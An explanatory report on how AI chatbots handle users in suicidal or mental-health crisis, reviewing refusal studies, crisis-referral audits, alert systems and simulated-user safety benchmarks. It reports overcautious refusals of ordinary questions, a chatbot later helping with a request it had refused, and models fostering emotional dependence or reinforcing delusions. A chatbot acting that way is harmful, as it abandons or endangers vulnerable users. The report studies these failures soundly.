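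Alexandre Hudon, one of the reviewers, wrote in Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* that there is no reliable estimate of how often such harms occur or whether they are increasing. A rough calculation shows why the number of cases can't settle the matter. NPR puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million. If they died by suicide at about the worldwide rate, roughly 9 per 100,000 a year, about 81,000 would die each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, and many of them would have mentioned their distress to it. If the chatbot raised the risk by 1%, about 800 more people would die each year, and nobody could detect that increase from news reports.

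They also couldn't reveal a fall of the same size. Some users say a chatbot kept them alive, like the respondent who called it a life-saving bridge. Bethanie Maples and colleagues reported in 2024 that about 3% of 1,006 surveyed students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. These users can't know what would have happened without the chatbot, but neither can a bereaved parent who believes a chatbot kept their child from confiding in others. Both kinds of testimony deserve to be taken seriously, but journalists are much more likely to hear about a death than about a crisis that someone survived.

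People who are already at higher risk may also use chatbots more. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, cites a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worsening mental health. This is some evidence that distress leads to heavy use rather than the other way round. But this is one study of teenagers in general, and an average could hide serious harm to a few of them.

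### Data that would separate the explanations

Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, proposes that users donate their transcripts and let researchers link the transcripts to their health records. Researchers could then see whether people's health worsened before or after they began using a chatbot heavily. To estimate how common harm is, they would also need data from unharmed users and from similar people who did not use chatbots.

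Even good records would leave the cause of harm uncertain. Someone whose depression is deepening may spend more time with a chatbot and later hurt themselves, without the chatbot use having caused the self-harm. Morrin also suggests asking people after a conversation how certain they are of a belief and how strongly they want to continue, then tracking their sleep and behaviour. This would show whether a user's state had changed, which no one can reliably tell from a transcript.

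Random assignment would deal with the remaining doubt about cause. Mehta and colleagues rightly say that inducing delusions for an experiment would be unethical, but researchers could instead compare an ordinary chatbot with one designed to be more protective.

| Suspected problem | What the protective version would do | What researchers would measure later |
|---|---|---|
| Affirming a harmful belief | Gently question the belief | How certain users are of it, and whether they act on it |
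| Repeated reassurance | Help the user to wait without an answer | How often they perform compulsions |
| Telling only the chatbot | Help the user to choose someone to tell | Whether they have told anyone |
| Drifting away from people | End long sessions and suggest contacting someone | Time with friends, and appointments kept |

If the protective version led to better results, that would be strong evidence that the chatbot's behaviour matters. If it made no difference, the suspected problem might be unimportant, or the new replies might not have worked.

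## When protective measures make users feel less safe

The protective chatbots in those proposed experiments would question users' beliefs, withhold reassurance and end long sessions, and some users would feel less safe as a result. Companies already use blunter measures meant to reduce harm: refusals, crisis referrals and alerts to other people. These can make a user regret having spoken openly. If enough users then stop confiding in the chatbot, a strict measure could prevent less harm than a mild one.

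### Refusals

A chatbot may refuse to give dangerous information, or it may refuse to discuss a subject at all. OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to give instructions for suicide or self-harm and to show crisis resources instead, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). Withholding instructions may delay someone long enough for a crisis to pass, and it takes away nothing that could help them. The case for refusing to discuss a subject is weaker because, although the chatbot avoids giving a bad answer, the user may have nobody else to ask.

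*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how refusals feel. The researchers surveyed 53 people in the United States: 32 who used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. They divide the experience of being refused into five phases, which begin before the refusal and continue after it.

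| Phase | What a user described | What participants proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations | News stories and friends had led him to think of ChatGPT as a friend | Explain the chatbot's limits at the start |
| Trigger | He mentioned that alcohol tired him more as he aged, and the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice | Ask what the user means before refusing |
| Wording | "I can't talk about that" made her feel ashamed | Blame the system's limits, not the user |
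| Referral | Advice to see a doctor felt obvious and patronising | Offer options that fit the person's circumstances |
| Aftermath | After ChatGPT refused, the user switched to Gemini | Check in later and help the user to find other support |

The man who had mentioned alcohol no longer felt that the chatbot was on his side. The refusal also made him wonder what would happen to the information he had shared, although nothing about his privacy had changed. A clarifying question would probably have avoided this, since he had not wanted medical advice.

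Gentler wording doesn't always help. One woman preferred blunt refusals because she could recognise them. She called softer refusals "camouflage" because the chatbot changed direction while seeming to continue the conversation. They made her less sure whether it was responding to her or following a safety rule.

The survey also asked participants to rate refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users' ratings averaged 3.64 and professionals' averaged 4.07, a difference that could be due to chance in groups this small. Participants expected the long-term effects (4.07) to be better than the short-term ones (3.49), which suggests that a refusal might hurt at first and help later. But they were rating written scenarios, mostly taken from online complaints, and the long-term ratings were predictions. Only 13 of the 32 users had themselves been refused while seeking support.

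In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) argue that an abrupt refusal can itself do harm. Someone who has confided in a chatbot comes to rely on it, and the refusal arrives when they most need support. They feel rejected, become more distressed and are less willing to seek help again, from AI or from people. Ni and Yang compare this to a therapist ending treatment without warning, which the profession regards as abandonment.

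One proposal is for a chatbot to explain its rules before any crisis. When it reaches a limit, it would acknowledge the user's feelings, make clear that the limit comes from its design, and offer two to four safe next steps.

Ni and Yang present this as a concept and a design hypothesis, and their only new data is an anonymous social media post. Interviews by Tang and colleagues support the idea that users can feel rejected, since one user felt "kind of betrayed" and another felt he was losing a friend. Whether feeling rejected leads users to avoid help is untested. The man who felt he was losing a friend later decided ChatGPT had been right to send him for help, and wished he had listened sooner.

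The proposed remedy could also cause problems. One of Ni and Yang's sample replies offers to continue "within what's safe for both of us", which implies that the conversation could hurt the chatbot. A user who believes this may become more attached to the chatbot and more hurt by its next refusal. Tang and colleagues suggest examining whether the product had earlier encouraged intimacy that it was always going to withdraw.

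No published trial seems to have assigned distressed users to different kinds of refusal and checked how they were doing a week later. Until one does, developers have good reason to make refusals clearer and less blaming, but not to make them easier to bypass. In Sophie Rottenberg's case, ChatGPT helped with a request it had earlier refused.

### Crisis referrals

Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users to crisis services if they express suicidal thoughts. The referral is meant to bring in a person who can judge the danger, stay in touch and send help if needed.

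Users' reactions seem to depend on whether they can use the help offered. The man who came to accept ChatGPT's advice lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. Another user interviewed by Tang and colleagues avoided the 988 crisis line because it had once checked her location and she worried about police coming to her door. She also has a disability and found suggestions to take a walk outside distressing. The professionals generally supported referrals because they did not trust a chatbot to handle a crisis, but one said that a crisis number on its own could make users feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them".

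Nobody knows how many chatbot users act on a referral. Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, knows of only one study of this, by the mental health organisation Koko. In *Chatbot Safety*, he reports that about a third of users said they would follow through. The researchers did not check whether they did, and Insel thinks far fewer probably called a crisis service.

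Research outside chatbots also suggests that few people act on a referral. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) tested advertisements that led people searching for crisis-related terms to a suicide hotline number. A later study of chatbots cites this trial as evidence that only a minority call. In two of the studies described earlier, fewer than half of callers followed through even when a crisis-line counsellor made the referral. None of the people surveyed by Ajmani and colleagues contacted a helpline after their chat.

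Low uptake is still a poor reason to stop offering referrals. Roughly 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent on ChatGPT. If 1% of them contacted a crisis line after seeing a referral, that would be 12,000 people a week, so the benefit could be large even if most users ignored the referral. It would be smaller if many of those 12,000 would have called anyway, or if the referral made other users close the app and tell nobody.

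### After the user declines

Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested how chatbots respond when a user turns down a referral. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. Opening statements ranged from a wish to be dead to an intention to act that day.

Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the script sent a refusal, such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". It repeated this until a reply contained no referral, up to ten times. The script then changed the subject to medieval history for ten messages to test whether the chatbot would bring up outside help again.

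All 2,550 conversations included a referral, nearly always in the first reply. The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending help after it was refused. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through an average of 0.01. The table shows five of the 17 chatbots.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals (% of conversations) | Asked about safety while the user was refusing (% of replies) | Referred again after the change of subject (% of conversations) |
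|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3 | 2.0 | 99.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0 | 97.0 | 82.7 |
| ChatGPT default model | 0.0 | 98.4 | 34.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0 | 83.5 | 1.3 |

Ranking the models by the first column alone would be misleading. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both dropped the referral before the tenth refusal in every conversation, but Claude raised it again later in three-quarters of them, as a tactful friend might, while DeepSeek almost never did. Gemini never dropped the referral but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe.

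Chatbots that stopped suggesting outside help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80 across the 17 chatbots). When one user declined outside help, Claude Opus 5 replied, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It also asked about the user's safety but no longer mentioned anyone else. That reply probably feels safer to the user than a repeated phone number, but it may also make them less likely to tell another person.

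The most obvious missed opportunity was asking users what kept them from seeking outside help. Of 8,818 replies that urged users to seek it, only 173 (2.0%) asked. Courses that teach laypeople to help someone who is suicidal include persuading the person to accept help, and Nepal and colleagues consider understanding the obstacles central to that. A professional interviewed by Tang and colleagues similarly suggested asking which of two crisis services the person would be more likely to use, to give them a real choice.

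How long a chatbot persisted depended somewhat on severity, but much more on which chatbot it was. Chatbots persisted through 4.3 refusals on average when the user had expressed intent, compared with 3.0 for a passive wish to be dead. They were also more likely to return to the referral after the change of subject when the user had expressed intent (68.4% compared with 40.0%).

Nepal and colleagues tested two versions of five product lines, and in all five the newer version persisted less with referrals. Persistence fell by about half in OpenAI's two lines and only slightly in the two Claude lines, where it was already near zero. The researchers can't say why. Developers may have reduced persistence to make conversations more comfortable for users who found repeated referrals irritating.

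Nobody can yet say whether that was a mistake, because the audit involved no real users and the best amount of persistence is unknown. The scripted user also never explained, softened or reconsidered. The researchers tested the models directly, without the instructions and safety features that companies may add to their apps. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. The first replies in the audit look much better, perhaps partly because the scripted opening lines were explicit.

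### Involuntary rescue on crisis lines

Alerting someone else is meant to protect people who can't or won't ask for help. Crisis lines have much more experience with this than AI companies do, and can go as far as involuntary rescue, sending emergency services without the caller's agreement.

*Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) examined 491 calls to eight American centres in 2012 in which the counsellor judged that the caller was at imminent risk of suicide.

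Counsellors secured the caller's cooperation in 76.4% of these calls, for example by agreeing on a safety plan, a follow-up call or a visit from a friend. This includes the 19.1% of calls in which the caller agreed to have emergency services come. Counsellors sent emergency services without the caller's agreement in 24.6% of calls. That rises to 27.7% if we include milder involuntary steps, such as involving a third party without permission. The cooperative and involuntary shares overlap because counsellors used both approaches in 35 calls.

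Rapport seemed to make involuntary steps less necessary. Counsellors took them in 18.2% of calls where the caller had engaged well and 53.7% of calls where the caller had not. Some callers may have been hard to engage because they were already in more danger, but the link remained after the researchers accounted for whether a suicide attempt was under way and for several other signs of risk. However, the counsellors rated engagement after the call, when they knew how it had ended.

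The counsellor's experience may also affect whether a caller meets the police. Volunteers took involuntary steps in 42.7% of their calls, compared with 23.7% for paid staff. Volunteers also had less practice with dangerous calls, because they answered calls for an average of 6.6 hours a week, compared with 28.5 hours for paid staff.

Gould and colleagues could not follow the callers afterwards, so they could not measure how many lives the rescues saved or how many people never called again. The case for rescue is strongest when an attempt is already under way, because the caller may urgently need medical help. An attempt was under way in 99 of the calls, and in nearly half of those, counsellors sent emergency services without the caller's agreement. The Lifeline's policy is to use involuntary rescue only as a last resort, because it can traumatise people and deter them from seeking help.

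### Fear of the police

The possibility of a rescue also affects people who never experience one. For *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, LaForge, Teo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 39 people aged 18 to 25 in Oregon who had had suicidal thoughts. Some feared that texting a crisis line would bring the police, put them in a psychiatric hospital or alert their parents. When the United States introduced 988, friends warned one man, Oliver, that it would call the police straight away. He looked into it and decided that this was untrue, but he remained afraid.

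Fewer than 1% of Crisis Text Line conversations lead to a response from emergency medical services or the police. This is compatible with Gould's figure of 24.6%, which covers only callers whom counsellors thought were in immediate danger. Emergency services would be very unlikely to come for someone like Petra, who has no plan. A chatbot that asked why she did not want to call could tell her this, although Oliver's experience suggests that the facts alone may not be enough.

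Fear can also change what people say once they make contact. Some of the young adults chose texting because they thought the counsellor couldn't find them, and LaForge and colleagues describe texters adjusting how much they disclosed so they could avoid emergency services. A counsellor may then underestimate the danger. The interviews can't show how common this is, since the participants were volunteers from one state and 85% were LGBTQ+.

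A professional in the study by Tang and colleagues described the same problem in therapy. When she has to intervene because of a client's suicidal intent, the client often feels betrayed and says they will tell her nothing more. She can hope to repair the relationship at later sessions, but a chatbot user may never return.

### What OpenAI's alerts do

OpenAI's alerts for adults are much milder than a rescue. A user can nominate one adult as a Trusted Contact, who has a week to accept. If software detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to do so within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message, without a transcript, saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in.

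This design protects several parts of felt safety. The user picks the contact, can remove them at any time, and hears about a possible alert before anyone sends it. As on the Lifeline, cooperation comes first. But Petra would have had to set up the feature before her bad night, and her sister would have had to accept. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that setup may be difficult for someone already in crisis. The advance warning also gives users a chance to stop typing or move to another chatbot.

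Teenagers have less control because parents who have linked their account to their child's can receive alerts when there are signs of acute distress. These alerts don't always work. Chakarian (2026) reported on failures that October in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*. An unreliable alert may be worse than none if teenagers hold back because they expect it to work, while parents assume that no alert means their child is fine.

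OpenAI has been more reluctant to involve the authorities. In August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The following month Sam Altman wrote that if a user under 18 was suicidal, the company would try to reach the parents and, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm. The announcement of Trusted Contact describes ChatGPT encouraging users to contact emergency services, but does not describe OpenAI contacting those services itself.

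### When a milder measure prevents more harm

A measure can protect only the people it reaches. Suppose 1,000 distressed users would talk to a chatbot over a month, and 100 of them would come to harm if the company did nothing. The company can choose between Measure A, which is strict and leads half of the users to leave or stop saying how bad things are, and Measure B, which is milder and drives away one user in ten.

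| | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who stay and disclose | 500 | 900 |
| Number of them who would have come to harm | 50 | 90 |
| Reduction in harm among them | 20% | 12% |
| Cases of harm prevented | 10 | 10.8 |
| Reduction across all 1,000 users | 10% | 10.8% |

Measure A works better for the people who stay, but measure B prevents slightly more harm overall. The difference is less than one case in 1,000 users, so a small change could reverse it. Measure A would prevent more harm than B if more than 54% of users stayed with it.

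The example also assumes that the users who stay are in as much danger as those who leave. If the half who stay with measure A would have suffered 60% of the harm, A prevents 12 cases and beats B, provided that those who stay with B would still have suffered 90% of it. But people with a plan may have the most reason to fear an alert, and so may be more likely to leave. If those who stay with A would have suffered only 40% of the harm, A prevents 8 cases.

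The assumption that matters most is that leaving neither helps nor harms anyone. We can relax it with a simple formula:

total reduction = *sr* + (1 − *s*)*g*

Here *s* is the share of users who stay and disclose, *r* is the reduction in harm among them, and *g* is the reduction among everyone else, which is positive if people who leave tend to call a friend instead but may be negative if they tend to tell nobody.

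| Effect on users who leave or hold back | Total reduction with A | Total reduction with B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rises by 5% | 7.5% | 10.3% |
| No change | 10% | 10.8% |
| Harm falls by 2% | 11% | 11% |
| Harm falls by 5% | 12.5% | 11.3% |

The two measures reduce total harm equally if harm among users who leave or hold back falls by just 2%. A company therefore can't choose between them by counting how many users stay, even if it knows exactly how well each measure works for the users who stay.

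Counting every harm equally is also a simplification. If measure A prevented deaths and measure B mostly prevented suicidal thoughts from returning, A could be the better choice even though it prevented fewer harms. A company could also use the strict measure only for people in immediate danger, as the Lifeline does with involuntary rescue. That would drive away fewer users, but some would still leave because, like Oliver's friends, they expected the strict measure to apply to them.

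A company can estimate from its own records how many users come back, and perhaps how openly they write, but not what happened to the users who don't return. A user who left because she had started talking to her sister would look the same in those records as one who had stopped talking to anyone.

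## What current chatbot safety tests measure

Trials with people in crisis are slow and ethically difficult, so developers and outside researchers rely mostly on simulated-user tests, in which one program plays the distressed person and another usually grades the chatbot's replies. These tests can't hurt anyone, and a team can repeat them whenever a new model comes out. They measure how the chatbot behaves, but not whether people feel safer or come to less harm. The simulated user has no suicidal thoughts that could fade or return, and if it wrote that it felt safe, that would not be evidence of how a person would feel.

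*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, scored ten models on how consistently they showed helpful or harmful behaviour in 48,540 simulated conversations. Because no people took part, the benchmark did not measure the impact on humans its title refers to.

### One test, from persona to grade

VERA-MH tests how a chatbot responds to someone who may be suicidal. A team at Spring Health, whose prototype chatbot appears in the trials above, developed the test with outside advice. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe the current version in *VERA-MH*.

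The test starts from 100 personas. Thirty are at high risk of suicide, thirty at medium risk, thirty at low risk and ten at no risk. Each also has an age, a recent trigger, a degree of isolation and a tendency to reveal or hide suicidal thoughts. For example, a persona might have just quarrelled with her brother and be reluctant to mention suicide.

A language model then plays each persona in two conversations of up to 30 turns. In early versions, the simulated users wrote polished paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers told them to write more like the persona and to leave once they expected nothing more useful from the chatbot. Many now leave in apparent frustration.

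Another language model, the judge, reads the transcript and answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. Within each of five areas it starts with the most serious failures, and it moves to the next area as soon as it finds one. Suppose the simulated Petra writes that everyone would be better off without her. The judge might grade an imagined reply like this:

| Area | What the chatbot did | Rating |
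|---|---|---|
| Detecting risk | Responded to the remark with concern | Best practice |
| Confirming risk | Never asked whether she was thinking of suicide | High potential for harm |
| Guiding her to human care | Gave the 988 number in a long, confusing list of services | Suboptimal |
| Supportive conversation | Was warm without agreeing with the remark | Best practice |
| Keeping to an AI's limits | Never reminded her that it was an AI | Suboptimal |

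Finally, the program works out how often the chatbot received each rating in each area, leaving out conversations where the area did not apply.

The clinicians who shaped the grading questions tried to anticipate how users would react. For example, a chatbot loses credit for repeating safety questions if the user's risk has not risen. But it gets the same credit for asking about suicide whether a real user like Petra would have felt cared for or pressured. The frustrated exits don't affect the grade, although they are the closest thing in the test to a user's reaction. VERA-MH also grades only the chatbot's text, so a helpline banner or an alert to a trusted contact doesn't change the result.

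### Whether the judge agrees with clinicians

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked an earlier version of the judge against clinicians. They simulated 90 conversations using ten personas and three chatbots. Three clinicians, from a pool of six, rated each conversation with the same questions as the judge. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

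*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is how much the raters disagreed, and *D*ₑ is how much they would have disagreed by chance. The clinicians' alpha was 0.77, so they disagreed 23% as much as they would have by chance. Alpha was 0.81 between the judge and the clinicians' majority view.

That is good agreement, but when two clinicians differed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", because a single answer can move a rating from the top of the scale to the bottom. The language model acting as judge missed between 15% and 23% of the failures that clinicians put in the most serious category, depending on which model was used.

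The simulated users were less convincing than the judge. Clinicians rated the realism of the users' communication at a median of 3 out of 5. How openly the users talked about suicide matched the researchers' instructions in only 36.5% of ratings. This matters because the test needs users who only hint at suicide, and a chatbot is more likely to miss a hint than a plain statement.

All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, which may have made them agree more than clinicians from different organisations would. The researchers also worked there and held shares in the company, though they published their conversations, ratings and code. Their results show that a program can stand in for these clinicians, but not whether clinicians can tell from a transcript who will come to harm. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the grades are related to real users' outcomes.

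### Fewer harmful replies, but incomplete help

The largest independent test so far found that chatbots had improved considerably. In August 2026 Transluce, an AI research organisation, published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 variants of AI models. It graded 14 behaviours, and describes half as clinically validated and half as exploratory. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. The newest reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for older ones such as GPT-4o. Recent models did worse when the danger was less obvious, for instance by helping with a story that seemed to be about the user's own suicide.

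Chatbots now fail more often by leaving out something helpful than by writing something harmful. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test from Scale AI, evaluated 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the user's messages in advance and settled on about ten criteria for each conversation. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content, but 70.3% of those for offering practical resources and only 46.0% of those for calming the situation.

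The result that attracted most attention was that in 35.3% of conversations where a model had clearly recognised the crisis (12,824 of 36,337), it then missed at least one resource or safety step that the clinician had asked for. Nix's article in TIME makes this sound worse than it was by reporting that chatbots frequently fail to refer users to help. When Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed step, 94.5% offered some route to human help and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. If those 200 are typical, chatbots offered no route to human help in about 2% of the crises they recognised, and most of the conversations with a missed step contained incomplete or generic guidance.

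An average improvement can also hide failures that barely change. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen et al., 2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, which failed 43.3% of the applicable safety criteria. Telling the chatbots the user's age and instructing them to focus on safety and avoid encouraging dependence reduced failures to 24.9%. Failures involving emotional dependence dropped from 54% to 15%, but the chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time and to self-harm about 75% of the time.

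Mock and colleagues also copied conversations at a key moment and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager. When the teenager pushed back against a limit the chatbot had set, failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points. When the teenager turned down outside help, more than 90% of the chatbots became more likely to encourage dependence. Because the copies were identical up to that point, this is good evidence that the user's reply changed the chatbot's behaviour, though it doesn't show how that behaviour affects a teenager.

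### When support counts as a failure

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that seem supportive but could make someone worse. They combined five vulnerabilities, such as depression and mania, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. Nine chatbots each talked to the resulting 30 users three times, for a total of 810 conversations. A judge scored the conversations for 13 kinds of risk.

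Risk scores rose as conversations went on and were highest when ordinarily supportive behaviour matched the user's particular vulnerability. Encouragement, for example, might help a discouraged person but push someone in a manic state towards a reckless decision. This resembles the case in which Petra feels safe while harm rises, but here the user was simulated and a judge predicted the harm. The simulated user was also trying to provoke a failure, so the scores don't show how often ordinary users have such conversations.

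Clinicians agreed with one another much less in this study than in the VERA-MH study. Ratings of how concerning each reply was had a correlation of 0.41 between two clinicians and 0.49 between the judge and a clinician. The judge therefore agreed with clinicians at least as much as they agreed with one another, but the clinicians' low agreement makes that an easy standard to meet.

Scores were lowest for users with obsessive-compulsive disorder and users who wanted reassurance. Chatbots may handle these conversations well, but a ten-turn test can't include someone coming back for the same reassurance day after day.

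The tests don't always reward the same behaviour. In DistressBench, longer replies tended to score higher because they have more room to meet the criteria. The top-scoring model's replies had a median length of 747 words, and it fell from first to seventh when Rein and colleagues adjusted for length. That adjustment may be too harsh, because a useful safety plan also takes up space. VERA-MH, by contrast, marks chatbots down for giving resources in an overwhelming way, and many of the people Siddals and colleagues interviewed found overly long replies frustrating. Only a study with real users could show whether someone in Petra's state would read 747 words.

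### What 20,000 real conversations add

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, Slingshot AI's chatbot for mental health support. The users had agreed to share their data for research. Four of the six researchers worked for Slingshot AI.

Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot can give crisis resources, and a separate classifier can display a banner. The researchers used a language model to search conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and clinicians read those that the model had flagged but the classifier had not. They confirmed 80 cases. The chatbot had given crisis resources in 77 of them, and the other three involved self-harm.

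Clinicians also read 600 random conversations to look for cases the search had missed. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot had given resources in all six. The researchers conclude that the true failure rate is probably below 0.5%, but that rate counts all conversations, including those with no sign of risk. Since only about 1% of conversations contained risk, a chatbot that missed half of those would also have a failure rate of 0.5%. With only six cases, the random sample alone can't rule out that Ash misses up to 46% of conversations that contain risk, though the result of 77 out of 80 is more reassuring.

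Real users also write things that test designers might not think of. One user referred to thoughts of self-harm in a private code of shapes and colours. The classifier missed it, but the chatbot recognised it and gave crisis resources.

Stamatis and colleagues argue that judging safety only by whether a reply contains a hotline number can be misleading. Someone who mentions having been suicidal years ago may need a thoughtful answer more than a crisis script. They did not measure this, and their own main result is based on whether users received crisis resources.

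The audit counted three conversations as failures, but two of them may have turned out well. In one, the chatbot gave no hotline number, but the user promised to contact another person. In the other, the user wrote afterwards that the urge to self-harm had gone away. The audit would count a conversation as a success even if the user received a hotline number, ignored it and hurt themselves the next day.

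### From a graded reply to a person's safety

A high grade proves that a chatbot reduces harm only if several assumptions hold, and researchers have mostly tested the early ones, such as whether simulated users resemble real ones. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests chatbots in conversations of up to 20 turns, compared its synthetic patients with real conversations between people and AI. Its developers believe it is the first mental health benchmark to do so. Transluce used anonymised data from OpenAI and Anthropic to make its simulated users more realistic. It also compared models tested through developers' interfaces with the apps that most people use. Apart from showing banners with crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer.

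| Assumption | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|
| The judge grades as clinicians would | Yes. Agreement was strong for VERA-MH and weaker for Weilnhammer and colleagues |
| Simulated users resemble real ones | Partly, through clinicians' ratings and the comparison in K-Bench |
| The tested model behaves like the app | Partly, by Transluce |
| Distressed users feel safer or say more when the replies have better grades | Apparently not |
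| They are more likely to get help | Apparently not. The Koko study of referrals recorded what users intended to do, not what they did |
| They come to less harm | Apparently not |

The closest evidence for the last assumption comes from the trial of counsellor training on crisis lines, which tested human counsellors and measured nothing after the call.

Most of the behaviours that current chatbot safety tests grade, such as asking about suicide or suggesting a friend to call, have benefits that depend on how the user responds. A chatbot that withholds dangerous information, however, may protect a user even if the refusal annoys them.

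A rough calculation shows why the untested steps matter most. Suppose that grades have a correlation of 0.9 with clinicians' judgement, that this judgement has a correlation of 0.4 with whether users contact someone, and that contacting someone has a correlation of 0.3 with having fewer suicidal thoughts. If each step affects only the next, the correlations multiply:

0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11

With these invented figures, a perfect judge would raise the result only to 0.12. As long as the later links are weak or unknown, better agreement between judges and clinicians does little to improve how well a grade predicts harm.

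### What companies publish and the law requires

OpenAI has published more about distressed users than most companies have, but it hasn't published what happens to them after their conversations. Its figures cover how many users show signs of suicidal planning, how often its models follow its own standards, and how long teenagers spend on ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports more than a billion weekly users. If 0.15% of them still show signs of suicidal planning or intent, that is now at least 1.5 million people a week. MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed experts, covers everyday stress and relationships as well as emergencies, but it also grades the model's responses rather than what happens to users.

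Other developers also mostly publish test scores. According to *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), the health testing that AI companies report now centers on HealthBench, an earlier OpenAI test. Transluce has released a dataset describing how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, which may make future tests more realistic. No major developer seems to publish how many distressed users reached human help or later hurt themselves.

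Chatbots built for mental health have a similar gap, even in studies with real participants. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found that few monitored harmful events systematically. It also found that most procedures for referring people in a crisis were underdeveloped.

SB 243, the California law that requires companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services, also requires companies to report annually from July 1, 2027. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22603*, companies must state how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and for preventing their chatbots from making harmful replies about suicide. A state office will publish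 data from the reports. The law allows only this information in the reports, so they won't cover whether anyone used a referral or came to harm.

Even as a measure of behaviour, the count will be hard to interpret. It could rise because more users are in distress, because the company's software detects distress more often, or because the chatbot repeats itself. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 suicidal users. If one chatbot refers each user once and the other does so ten times, the companies could report 1,000 and 10,000 referrals. A low number could mean that few users were suicidal or that the chatbot missed most of them.

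AB 1988, a 2026 California bill, would impose a stricter requirement, according to a California Legislature analysis. If a user showed credible signs of a crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the case. A count of these pauses would not show whether they brought in someone able to judge the danger or left the user with nobody to talk to.

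## How safety evaluations should weigh feelings against outcomes

A company that measured both how safe its users felt and how many came to harm would still have to decide what to do when the two measures conflict. Doctors, ethicists and people who have used mental health services have argued about similar conflicts in health care, and their arguments suggest four positions.

### Only outcomes count

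Safety evaluations are meant to prevent harm. If feeling safe protects people, for instance by getting them to talk, that protection will already show up as less harm. Scoring the feeling as well would count the same benefit twice, or count a benefit that didn't occur if people felt safer but harm didn't fall.

The moral premise behind this is that protecting life takes precedence over other values. *Ethical Perspectives to Guide Decision-Making*, a chapter in a book on the ethics of suicide prevention, describes this as a "moralist" position. Someone who accepts it won't trade lives for any amount of comfort.

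Supporters can also point to *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton et al., 2012), which found that more satisfied patients had a 26% higher risk of death (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%). But *The Patient Experience and Health Outcomes* (Manary et al., 2013) notes that an average of 3.9 years passed between the care patients rated and the outcome, and that Fenton and colleagues relied on patients' own reports of their health to adjust for risk. It suggests that these features may explain why the result conflicts with hospital studies.

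Deciding which outcomes count is harder. Knowles, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting a codesign process with young people to prioritize outcomes*, worked with 28 young people in New Zealand and Britain to choose outcomes for a review of prevention programmes in schools and colleges. All had experience of self-harm or suicide, either their own or that of someone close to them. In the final vote, better coping received 10 votes, a safer and more accepting environment 8, and less self-harm only 2. The young people thought a fall in self-harm could be misleading, because something nobody was measuring might have got worse. They also worried that people would experience a relapse as failure.

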